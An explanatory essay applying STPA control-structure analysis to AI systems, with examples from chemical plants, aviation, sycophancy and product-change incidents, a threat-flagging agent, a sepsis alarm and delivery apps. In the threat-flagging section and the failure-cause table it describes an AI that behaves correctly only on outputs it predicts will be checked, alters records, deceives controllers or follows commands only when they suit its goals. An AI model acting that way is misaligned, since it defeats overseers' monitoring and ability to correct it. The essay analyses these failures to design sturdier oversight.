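# Control structures for AI in socio-technical systems: the AI as controlled process, controller and controlling agent

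## What is a control structure?

A control structure is a model of a system as a set of feedback loops arranged by authority. It shows which parts of the system constrain which others, and what information the constraining parts get back. Safety engineers draw control structures of aircraft, chemical plants and drug pumps to find out how these systems could hurt people before anyone is hurt. Researchers now draw them for AI systems too, using boxes that can each represent a piece of software, a person or a whole company.

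The model is part of STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson proposed the theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and expanded it into a book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for applying the theory to a particular design. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, explains how to carry it out.

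### One loop

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The thermostat is the controller, and the air in the room is the controlled process, the thing it acts on. The thermostat has two control actions, turning the heat on and turning it off, which a valve on the boiler (the actuator) carries out. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the air temperature and sends the reading back to the thermostat as feedback. The thermostat also contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's representation of the controlled process, here just a stored number for the current temperature. The control algorithm is the rule for choosing an action, here turning the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21.

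The thermometer measures, the stored number changes, the rule determines the action, the valve moves, the air warms, and the thermometer measures again. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the stored number climbs to 24 while the room stays at 15, and the heating stays off. Every part works, but the room is cold because the process model no longer matches the room.

The same parts are present when a person controls people. For example, a shift manager in an industrial bakery controls a crew of six on a conveyor line that runs through an oven.

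| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Shift manager |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The thermostat | The manager |
| Controlled process | The air in the room | The crew |
| Control actions | Heat on, heat off | Stop the line, restart it, move someone to another station |
| Actuator | Boiler valve | Radio, posted rota |
| Feedback | Temperature reading | Reports of jams, headcount, output |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Line counter, the manager's own eyes |
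| Process model | One stored number | Beliefs about who is where and which machines are running |
| Control algorithm | Two threshold rules | Procedures, training, experience |

Leveson and Thomas use the same vocabulary for human and computer controllers, except that they call a person's process model a mental model. It plays the same role in the loop. They describe both pilots and brake computers as having "beliefs", though for a computer this means only stored state.

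Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, contain a model of it, and be able to find out what state the system is in. These conditions help in checking whether a supposed controller really is one. A shift manager who can give any order but sits in an office and receives no reports meets the first two conditions but fails the last, and the manager's mental model soon becomes outdated as well.

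Missing feedback can cause what looks like bad behaviour. Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same production parts held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it brakes to a stop. The simulator did not show the dip, so pilots pressed longer and harder. Strengthening the pedals or reprimanding the pilots would not have addressed the cause.

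Feedback can also be misleading. Leveson describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had. The signal measured electrical power at the valve, not the valve's position.

A controller sometimes acts before it gets feedback, using a prediction from its model. Engineers call this feedforward control. A driver who sees a hill presses the accelerator before the car slows, and the shift manager calls in two extra people before a holiday. Controllers often combine feedforward and feedback control, using feedback to correct small errors in their predictions.

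### Two loops, and how to read the drawing

The bakery crew follows orders and also runs the machinery by setting the belt speed, clearing jams and reading the gauges. This creates a second control loop beneath the first, and the crew belongs to both.

```
              Shift manager
 stop, restart,   |   ^   jams, headcount,
 assign stations  v   |   output
                  Crew
 belt speed,      |   ^   oven temperature,
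 power on/off     v   |   belt position
            Conveyor and oven
```

Each box in the drawing has authority over the boxes beneath it. Downward arrows are control actions, upward arrows are feedback, and sideways arrows are other information passed between parties that do not control each other. The crew is both a controlled process for the boxes above it and a controller of those below. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, draws a chemical plant the same way. The plant manager sends down resources, production targets and schedules, and receives feedback about plant status and problems. A control room operator lower down acts on the equipment. More levels can be added above these, up to regulators and legislatures. A controller may also skip a level, as when pilots bypass the automation and brake by hand.

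The arrows in a control structure represent functional rather than physical connections. A command to a remotely piloted aircraft may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a transmitter, a satellite and a receiver, but the first drawing needs only one arrow from pilot to aircraft. Leveson and Thomas want the arrow's label to name the command and leave out the medium. A control structure therefore omits most physical relations, such as which components are close enough for a fire to spread between them.

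A control structure shows where information goes, as a data-flow chart does, but also whether it serves as an order, a report or neither. Telling orders from reports takes some care because both can trigger a response. A high temperature reading makes a controller switch on a fan, but the sensor does not control that controller. Similarly, a pilot who declares an emergency prompts air traffic control to act but has no authority over it. Leveson and Thomas identify control by a goal, a purposeful decision in pursuit of it and, typically, supervision of the level below.

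They add that mistakes on this point usually matter little. An analyst who labels a control action as feedback will miss it when examining commands, but will consider in a later step what happens if the same signal arrives late or never. That seems right for finding hazards, but it is less reassuring for anyone using the diagram to work out who is responsible for what.

A diagram of the control structure is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw, such as a party that gives orders without the feedback it needs to choose them well, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same machine when neither can detect the conflict.

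### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

In STPA, analysts decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent before they draw the control loops. A loss is unacceptable damage to something that stakeholders value. Examples are a death, a wrecked vehicle, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. Distinguishing the two keeps the analysis on what designers can change. At a nuclear plant, for example, the hazard is an escape of radioactive material and the loss is deaths downwind. Engineers cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the nearby city, but they can control whether the material escapes.

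A safety constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy, obtained by negating a hazard. In the bakery, one loss is an injury to a worker. The corresponding hazard is a worker within reach of a moving belt, so the constraint is that the belt must not move while anyone is within reach. A second hazard is bread that stays in the oven long enough to catch fire.

An unsafe control action is one that, in a particular context, leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four kinds and call the list "provably complete". Applied to the manager's order to stop the line, they look like this:

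1. The order does not come when the situation requires it. A worker reaches into the belt to clear a jam, and the manager does not stop the line.
2. The order comes when it should not. The manager stops the line while the oven is full, and the bread catches fire.
3. The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence. The manager stops the line, but only after the worker has reached in.
4. The order lasts too long or ends too soon. The manager holds the line still and releases it before the worker is clear.

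An order can be safe in one context and unsafe in another, so every entry has to name its context. The second kind has subcategories for orders that carry an amount or a direction. For example, an aircraft's brake computer may brake on landing, as it should, but too weakly or harder on one side. The fourth kind applies only to actions that have a duration. If the analysts treat "stop" and "restart" as two separate orders, the early release counts as a restart that comes too soon, which is the third kind, so they still catch it. Analysts keep an entry even if a safeguard should catch the problem, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work.

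The method has four steps. First, analysts define the purpose of the analysis, meaning its losses, hazards, constraints and system boundary. Second, they model the control structure. Third, they ask how each control action could be unsafe in each of the four ways, and invert every answer into a constraint on that controller. Last, they write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would fail between the controller and the process. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) keeps these steps and gives the last one a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there.

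A death on a military aircraft shows why the second sort of scenario matters. A maintenance worker in the path of the bomb bay door set a mechanical lock to hold it open. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but the lock held it. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the command took effect and the door closed, killing him. Leveson and Thomas use the case to illustrate delay, where a command takes effect after the conditions in which it was given have changed.

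### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods explain an accident as a chain of events, most of them failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the weakened tank bursts under pressure. The remedy is to break the chain with stronger parts, spares or barriers. Leveson grants that this works well for relatively simple systems and for losses that begin with a broken component, but she objects that accidents also happen when every part works as designed.

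Her example is a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as its requirements specified. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. The software lacked the constraint that it must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve, and more reliable parts would not have made up for that.

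Thomas (2018) describes a deadlier case, the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, at Warsaw in September 1993. The software detected landing from a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and from wheels turning at 72 knots or more. A crosswind brought the aircraft down on one side first, and the wheels skimmed over the wet runway. The reverse thrusters did not deploy until nine seconds later, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

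Leveson takes such cases to show that safety is not a property of individual parts. An engineer can state how reliable a valve is, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it.

She also thinks that chains depend too much on the judgment of the person telling the story. Before an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its pilot asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach and then typed R into the flight computer. R selected a different radio beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible ways to explain the link between the request and the typing of R, from a cross-check that the crew skipped to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases, and each would yield a different "cause".

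In STAMP, the analyst asks which safety constraint the system violated and why the control structure did not enforce it, rather than tracing a chain of events. Component failure is one possible reason among several. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI, where a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to a hazard.

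### What "control" covers

Leveson and Thomas use "control" to mean anything that keeps a system within its limits, though people from outside engineering may take it to mean something like military command. Some controls are part of the design, such as a mat that cuts the power to a robot when someone steps on it, or an old railway signal whose weighted arm drops to "stop" if the cable breaks. Manufacturing and maintenance procedures also count, as do regulation, the courts, insurance, culture, incentives and self-interest.

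A feedback loop is therefore only one form of control, and it is not the first choice. The best option is a design that cannot produce the hazard, such as a plant that uses a harmless substance instead of a toxic one. Passive controls like the railway signal, which rely on gravity or another physical principle, are the next best. Active control, where something must detect a problem and correct it in time, gives designers the most freedom but can fail in the most ways.

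Because the definition is so broad, the same downward arrow may stand for a boiler valve that moves in a second or for a safety standard that, as Leveson notes, can take years to develop. The arrow does not show how fast or strong a control is, so analysts who need that information have to write it beside the diagram.

An arrow for an instruction shows only that a way to send it exists, or will exist once someone builds the system. It does not guarantee that the instruction will be obeyed. When air traffic control instructs a flight crew, the radio may be dead, the instruction may be wrong, or the crew may ignore it. Sometimes the crew should ignore it, because the safety of the flight requires it. Air traffic control manages the airspace, but the pilots have final authority over the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas still count this relation as control.

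## When is the AI itself controlled, and when is it one part of what is controlled?

Barrett and colleagues distinguish two ways to define the controlled process in a control structure for an AI product. In direct control of AI, the controlled process is the AI itself, and the controller tries to keep the AI's behaviour within limits. In control of a system that includes AI, the controlled process is a larger activity, such as answering a bank's customers, and the AI is one part of it alongside staff, other software and procedures.

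They also sketch an automated controller between people and the process, an AI that assists a human controller, control loops arranged in layers or side by side, loops that change over an AI system's life, and loops that a hostile party subverts.

To choose between the two main arrangements, an analyst can take a hazard from the first step of the analysis and ask whether it could occur even if every output of the AI were correct. If it could, the controlled process needs to include more than the AI.

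### Controlling the AI

In direct control, the controller is usually a team at the company that trained the model or runs the product. The team can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text), retrain or replace the model, limit who can use it and what it can access, or shut it down. The team gets feedback from tests before release, sampled outputs, user ratings and complaints.

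OpenAI used two of these control actions within two days in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see the problem. They changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

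Before the release, automated tests of behaviour looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had reacted well. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was a poor way to catch a model that had become too agreeable.

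Even in direct control, it takes some thought to say where the AI ends. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes that the company made in spring 2026 to its coding tool, Claude Code, and related products:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before answering. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, and the model seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
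- On 16 April it added a prompt instruction to keep answers short, which made the model's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

All three changes were in the product around the model. The interface that outside developers use to access the models directly was unaffected. An analyst who drew only the model's weights (the numbers set during training) would have left out every change that caused or ended the trouble. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an AI system more widely, to include things such as its prompts and the databases it searches. That definition fits direct control better because it covers what the controllers can adjust.

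### Controlling the activity around it

In the second arrangement, the controller wants an activity to turn out well. The controller may be a hospital manager, a head of customer service or a public agency, and may be unable to retrain the model. But it can hire or move staff, change the procedure, add a second check, narrow the AI's role or go back to doing the work by hand. The feedback is also about the activity, and includes missed cases, waiting times, staff reports and news from outside.

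*The Loss of Control Playbook* concentrates on factors outside the AI, including what people intend to use it for and the environment they put it in, because researchers do not yet understand well how an AI's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. A manager can restrict the AI's use and environment without knowing much about the model's internals.

Suppose a bank has a chatbot that answers customers' questions and passes suspected fraud on to staff. An analyst could draw it either way.

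| | The chatbot is the controlled process | Customer service is the controlled process |
|---|---|---|
| Kept within limits | What the chatbot writes and does | Whether customers get correct help in time |
| Controller | The team that runs the chatbot | The head of customer service |
| Control actions | Change the prompt, replace the model, restrict its access to accounts, switch it off | Add staff, send more cases to people, require a second check, withdraw the chatbot |
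| Feedback | Test results, reviewed answers, ratings | Waiting times, complaints, fraud losses, staff reports |
| A loss the drawing misses | The chatbot passes on a fraud report correctly, but nobody reads the queue overnight and the customer loses money | After a model update the chatbot reassures customers about risky payments. Customers are content and complaints stay low until the money has gone |

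When it is unclear which drawing a product needs, the larger one is the safer start because what it omits is easier to add later. An analyst who starts with customer service can later draw the loop inside the chatbot's box. Starting with the chatbot leaves the night staff outside the boundary, and adding detail inside the box will not include them.

### An AI that flags threats in chats

Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical case of the second kind. A national intelligence agency obtains legal access to the group chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism. It deploys an AI agent to read the chats and flag any in which someone is planning a bombing. The agent can also search the internet, news feeds and other intelligence data. Its flags go to human intelligence officers, and the system records unflagged chats so that people can check them later.

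```
              Human controllers
 change terms,    |   ^   samples of flagged
 update or stop   |   |   and unflagged chats,
 the AI, add      |   |   threats known from
 screening        v   |   other sources
   AI agent --> flags --> intelligence officers
```

The controlled process includes both the AI and the officers who receive its flags. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat. Barrett and colleagues name no other loss, although they want the controllers to keep false alarms within limits and mention the people affected by false alarms in one row of their results. An agency doing this analysis in practice would presumably add the arrest of an innocent person as a loss, since STPA derives its constraints only from the listed losses.

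The controllers are the people who oversee the system, and they can commit all four kinds of unsafe control action. They may leave an inadequate agent running, change a working agent and so cause new errors, withdraw a faulty one too late, or return it to service because they wrongly believe it is now safe. For example, they may check a sample of the AI's decisions, miscalculate its error rate, and then make the wrong change or none.

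People also serve as the actuator. They can update the agent, make it more sensitive to certain terms, add terms that should produce a flag, exclude terms that should not, or screen flagged chats before anyone acts on them. This actuator can fail through delay, because testing and approval take time and the suspects may adopt new coded language before the change arrives.

Four of those five actions change the AI or what it flags, and only the extra screening changes the work around it. Barrett and colleagues model the larger system but give its controllers mainly actions for direct control. They don't list hiring more officers, for example, though a shortage of officers contributes to one of their scenarios.

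Within the controlled process, the AI's training may conflict with its task. For example, if its developers trained it to value privacy highly, it may hold back flags that would identify individuals. The controllers do not know that the privacy goal has this effect, so they do not correct for it.

In another scenario, the controllers make things worse by correcting an AI that is right. They have given it a list of terms to flag. During use, the AI finds patterns in the chats that indicate bomb plots more reliably than the listed terms do, and it starts flagging by those patterns instead. A reviewer then finds an unflagged chat that contains a listed term, mistakes this for an error, and orders a correction. If the correction succeeds, the AI returns to the less reliable rule and the agency is more likely to miss a plot. In a variant, the AI stops flagging one term because it produces more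 false alarms than the officers can handle, and the controllers force it to resume.

The reviewer is unlikely to get this right, because a listed term with no flag looks the same whether the AI has found a better rule or has gone wrong. Checking chats against the list measures only whether the AI follows it. Showing which rule works better would take knowledge of real plots, which is rare. The scenario also stipulates that the AI is right. Real controllers could not assume this, so overruling the AI might well be sensible given what they know. It would help to require the AI to report whenever it departs from the list and give its reason, much as a pilot who cannot follow an instruction tells air traffic control.

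The sensor has two channels. People sample flagged and unflagged chats, and they compare the AI's flags with threats they learn of from other sources. The sampling fails if the AI can predict which outputs people will check and behaves as instructed only on those. The sample then looks better than the rest, and the controllers see no reason to act. Choosing chats at random, by a method the AI cannot access, would prevent this, but it would not help if the AI could alter the records.

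### A real flag that went no further

In February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, exposed a real system with a similar structure. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the 18-year-old suspect allegedly killed eight people before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June.

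O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI later made the criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

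A diagram of the detector alone would show a success, because the detector flagged the account. Whatever went wrong happened after that, in a part of the process that only the larger diagram includes. The ban also had a weakness, because OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return but learned of the suspect's second account only after her name became public.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it disagree about who decided not to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on suits alleging that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert them. OpenAI denies the claims. By the company's account, reviewers applied too strict a threshold, and the remedy is a better one. If the plaintiffs are right, there was another controller above the reviewers, and changing the threshold would not change that controller's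 power.

### How an AI can cause each part to fail

Barrett and colleagues built their chat case from a more general list of ways in which an AI inside the controlled process can undermine each part of the control loop. They intend the list as prompts for writing loss scenarios.

| Part of the loop | Causes connected with AI | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | AI develops faster than regulation; people come to depend on it; it works faster or knows more than its controllers | Safety constraints are missing or outdated, or the controllers know they should act and do not |
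| Process model | Wrong beliefs about the AI's goals, abilities, past behaviour or awareness of its situation; unnoticed changes in the AI or its surroundings; deception | The controllers trust the AI where they should not, or prepare for a weaker system than the one they have |
| Controlled process | The AI acts on its own account, changes through learning or updates, or pursues intermediate goals that conflict with its orders | The AI ignores some control actions, or follows them only when they suit its goals |
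| Actuator and sensor | People cannot see how the AI reaches its outputs; the AI acts autonomously | Feedback is wrong or missing, or the AI does not accept that a command is genuine |

Some causes appear in more than one row because a change in one part of the loop can leave a controller with a false belief about it. For example, when a developer updates an AI model, the controlled process changes, and if nobody tells the controllers, their process model becomes wrong.

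The entry on dependence covers situations in which the controller has the authority and feedback to act but does not. A company may need the revenue, a hospital may no longer have the staff to work without the AI, or executives may have staked their reputations on it. Barrett and colleagues also describe controllers who relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, which they take as proof that it was unnecessary.

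One of their scenarios for the process model resembles the ChatGPT update. In that scenario, training has optimised the AI for something slightly different from what the controllers believe, and the tests cannot distinguish the two. OpenAI wanted helpful answers but partly rewarded answers that users liked. The match suggests that the list describes problems that occur in practice, although most AI incidents would probably match something on a list this broad.

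Barrett and colleagues analyse only one arrangement in detail, in which human controllers oversee a process with an AI inside it. They cover only the operating phase, although they sketch how the control loops differ in other phases of an AI's life. They leave out AI advisers, AI controllers, malicious people, and interactions with other systems or among several AI agents inside one process. They treat regulators only as a source of safety constraints. They found the framework "straightforward to apply" to the chat case, but they had designed both the framework and the case, and they did not test the result on a real agency's system. They call their table preliminary and do not claim it is complete.

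### What 200 reviews a day can show

Both arrangements depend on people noticing that the AI has changed, and often the only direct evidence is a sample of its outputs. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a day and reviewers check 200 of them, chosen at random. Normally 0.5% of outputs are faulty, but one morning an update raises this to 1.5%.

The number of faulty outputs goes from 50 a day to 150. The reviewers see only a fiftieth of them, so the number they should expect to find goes from 1 to 3. Chance moves the daily count around by more than enough to hide that:

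| Faults found in one day's sample | Chance at 0.5% | Chance at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 74% | 20% |
| 2 | 18% | 22% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% |

On one day in five after the update, the reviewers find no more faults than their old daily average. If they sound the alarm at three faults, they will also sound it on 8% of ordinary days, or two to three times a month. A count of exactly three is 3.7 times as likely at the new rate as at the old. If the reviewers initially thought there was a 2% chance that the AI had changed, that count should raise their estimate only to about 7%.

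A week of samples is much better evidence. The reviewers then have 1,400 outputs, with an expected 7 faults at the old rate and 21 at the new one. If they act on 14 or more faults, they would act in about one week out of 80 at the old rate and in about 96% of weeks at the new rate. But while they wait, the AI produces about 1,050 faulty outputs instead of 350.

Instead of waiting for a fixed week to end, reviewers can keep a running total of the difference between each day's count and the usual average. Engineers call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* recommends it for small, persistent changes. In this example, reviewers would add each day's count minus one. At the old rate the positive and negative differences tend to cancel, while at the new rate the total rises by about two a day.

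Faults at these rates occur in practice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A change on 29 August to how the company distributed its traffic increased the share. Some misdirected requests may still have produced answers that looked normal, so the rate a reviewer could have detected may have been lower. In the Claude Code case of 2026, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

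The arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise two in three, the expected number of faults they report goes from 0.67 to 2, a change that is harder to spot. A fault that affects only one group of sessions also appears less often in a random sample of all sessions than in a sample of that group. The bug that deleted old reasoning affected only sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour, so reviewers who took all 200 outputs from resumed sessions would have seen it far more often than reviewers who sampled from all sessions.

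Dilution is worst for the hazard in the chat case. Suppose one of 10,000 chats in a day contains a bomb plot that the AI failed to flag. A random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it, and doubling the sample raises this only to 4%. To find a missed plot in time, the controllers would have to rely almost entirely on their other channel, learning of threats from elsewhere.

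## When does an AI that advises people become a controller?

A human controller may also use an AI to help choose control actions. For example, a physician may receive a risk score for a patient, or a manager a list of employees who seem to be breaking a rule. The AI supplies information, and the person officially makes every decision.

### Two process models

A physician needs a process model of the patient. A physician advised by an AI also needs a model of the AI that covers what data it uses, how often it is wrong and in which cases. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) includes both models in a human controller's mental model.

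An error in the second model spreads to the first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 infants are developing an infection. An alarm goes off for 16 of them and for 98 of the 980 others, so about 14% of alarms are correct. A physician who thinks the alarm goes off for only 1% of healthy infants would put the figure at 62% and might start antibiotics as a result, even though she has made no mistake about the infant and the alarm works as specified. The absence of an alarm can also mislead her, because four infected infants never set it off.

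Sometimes the person also supplies the AI's data. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a judge who enters a defendant's details into COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. If the judge misunderstands what data the program requires, she may enter the wrong details. In their scenario, COMPAS returns only a score, with no feedback on data quality, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake.

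### The PHASE study

Rismani and colleagues studied whether STPA works for machine learning and how it would need to change. They turned their findings into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they have revised since 2024. The guideline is based on three cases: a linear model that warns of sepsis in preterm infants, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards.

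The lead author did each analysis, checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and had the co-authors review the result. For the insulin case, she met two researchers monthly for eight months, and for the image case, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. But the sepsis case relies mainly on a published article and conversations with two people who worked on the model.

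In each case she drew three system boundaries, for instance around data collection or clinical use, and made a control diagram for each boundary, nine diagrams in total. The four steps of STPA still applied. The main changes were a wider list of losses, including privacy and creativity, and more attention to models whose abilities change after release.

The study also found that the same software can be a controlled process in one context and a controller in another. Analysts using PHASE should therefore model an AI's role separately for each way people use it. The sepsis case is the clearest example.

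### The sepsis alarm

Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous infection that infants develop after the first week of life from bacteria in their surroundings. Its signs resemble those of other conditions in newborns, and by the time a blood culture confirms it, the disease is well advanced. Physicians therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, although early antibiotics have side effects. A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model to estimate the risk before anyone suspects an infection. The model runs in shadow mode, meaning it makes predictions that clinicians do not use.

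Some hazards arise long before a physician sees an alarm. For example, the training data may contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. If worried physicians order an extra test, the model may learn that infants who had the test are often ill. Its alarm would then partly repeat the physician's own suspicion, and a physician who took it as a second opinion would be counting the same evidence twice.

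The model's developers also need a process model of the physicians. They test the alarm in simulations of its use over time, but Rismani and colleagues warn that these may rely on idealised data or on clinicians responding as expected. An alarm that does well in such a simulation can still do badly on a busy ward.

The study has two versions of the diagram for clinical use, one in which physicians may use the alarm as they see fit and one in which they have to use it.

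| | Optional use | Required use |
|---|---|---|
| Highest controller in the diagram | The physician | The early warning system |
| What the alarm is | Feedback to the physician | A control action on the physician |
| Main control actions | Order a blood culture; diagnose and prescribe | The same two, plus the alarm |

The software could be identical in both columns. The difference is a hospital rule, which an engineer who inspected only the model would not find.

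Rismani and colleagues list twelve unsafe control actions for clinical use. The physician may order a blood culture too late, or prescribe antibiotics to an infant who does not have sepsis. The alarm may fail to sound, sound falsely or late, or sound so often that clinicians start to ignore it. The alarm's faults count as unsafe control actions only if its use is required, but a careful analyst should find them with either diagram.

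The two diagrams differ on responsibility. If an infant receives antibiotics after a false alarm, the question under the first diagram is why the physician believed the alarm. Under the second, the questions are why the system issued it and who made it compulsory to follow. The second diagram leaves out whoever made that rule, presumably the hospital's management. A more accurate diagram would put management above both the alarm and the physician, since management can withdraw the rule and the alarm cannot enforce it alone.

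The alarm is still in shadow mode, so the analysts constructed a scenario in which its use is required. The scenario shows how the roles would change but gives no evidence of how physicians would behave.

### A test for who controls

Few organisations write down that staff must obey an AI, so the diagram needs a more practical test. Two of Ashby's conditions for control suggest one: can the person still affect the process, and still find out its state, when the AI is wrong? Four questions help to settle this:

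1. Who may decline the advice? If only the head of department can, the physician at the bedside does not control that decision.
2. What does declining cost? A physician who must write a justification each time she departs from the advice, and none when she follows it, will probably depart from it less often than she should.
3. How much time is there? A right to overrule is worth little if the AI's choice takes effect before anyone can examine the case.
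4. What independent information does the person have? A physician can examine the infant. Someone who sees only the risk score has nothing to compare it with.

The answers to these questions are matters of degree, and one bad answer can be enough to make the AI a controller. For example, a physician with full authority and plenty of time still cannot correct the AI if everything she knows about the patient comes from it.

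Measuring how often people follow the advice is a poor substitute for asking these questions. Physicians may act on an excellent test's results almost every time and still be in control, because they would notice and object if the results became absurd. Advice can also influence people without constraining them, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that control and feedback diagrams capture social influence and shared decisions poorly.

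California has written part of this test into law. Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots* explains that, from 1 January 2027, hospitals and clinics there must take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can exercise independent professional judgment when an AI informs a patient's care. A hospital would struggle to meet that duty if it required physicians to prescribe whenever a sepsis alarm went off. If it allowed them to disagree but gave them no time to do so, it might still formally comply, depending on what counts as a reasonable step.

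### Following wrong advice

A person who passes all four parts of the test may still accept wrong advice. The tendency to rely on an automated system despite evidence against it is called automation bias. Barrett and colleagues describe a related distinction in the literature between active loss of control, in which an AI undermines the people overseeing it, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the AI need not do anything unusual.

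Clinicians who get many false alarms may make the opposite error, ignoring or disabling the system and then missing the true alarms. A reviewer must therefore be judged on both how often she overturns wrong advice and how often she overturns right advice.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations. A reviewer overturns half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
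|---|---|---|
| Errors if the reviewer approves everything | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 50 | 10 |
| New errors she introduces | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 95 | 59 |

The review removes only five of 100 errors with the weaker AI, but the same reviewer nearly triples the number of errors with the better AI. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn wrong advice as right advice with the weaker AI, and more than 49 times as likely with the better one.

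This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed infection is far worse than an unnecessary blood culture, many extra tests can be justified to catch one more infection. But the calculation shows why adding a human reviewer is not automatically a safeguard, and why the reviewer's job gets harder as the AI improves.

Counting disagreements would not reveal either rate. In the first column, a perfect reviewer would overturn 10% of the recommendations, but a reviewer who overturned 10% at random would produce the same count. An organisation could learn more by giving reviewers simulated cases with known answers, including some where the AI's advice is wrong. The sepsis study lists overtrust as a possible cause of harm but does not measure it.

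### Software that directs workers

Delivery and ride-hailing apps come closer to outright control. A worker may never meet a manager, and software may choose the jobs, track the work and close the account of someone who falls short, which platforms call deactivation. The parts of a control loop are easy to identify:

| Part of the loop | A delivery app |
|---|---|
| Controlled process | Couriers and their deliveries |
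| Control actions | Offer a shift or an order, change a bonus, deactivate an account |
| Feedback | Location, delivery times, refused orders, customer ratings |
| Process model | The stored profile of each courier |
| Control algorithm | The rules or model that rank couriers and assign work |

A rating gives the software feedback about a delivery. If couriers know that a low score means fewer orders or deactivation, the rating also constrains what they do. The diagram should therefore show an upward arrow for the score and a downward arrow for its consequences.

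Couriers can often refuse an order, so an app might pass the first part of the test, but refusing can leave them worse off. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes research in which some workers said that bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work. The same page reports a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. People in that position cannot easily turn down work, even if the app lets them.

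Such software is also common outside the gig economy. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Those figures cover any such tool, so they do not show how many workers receive instructions through one.

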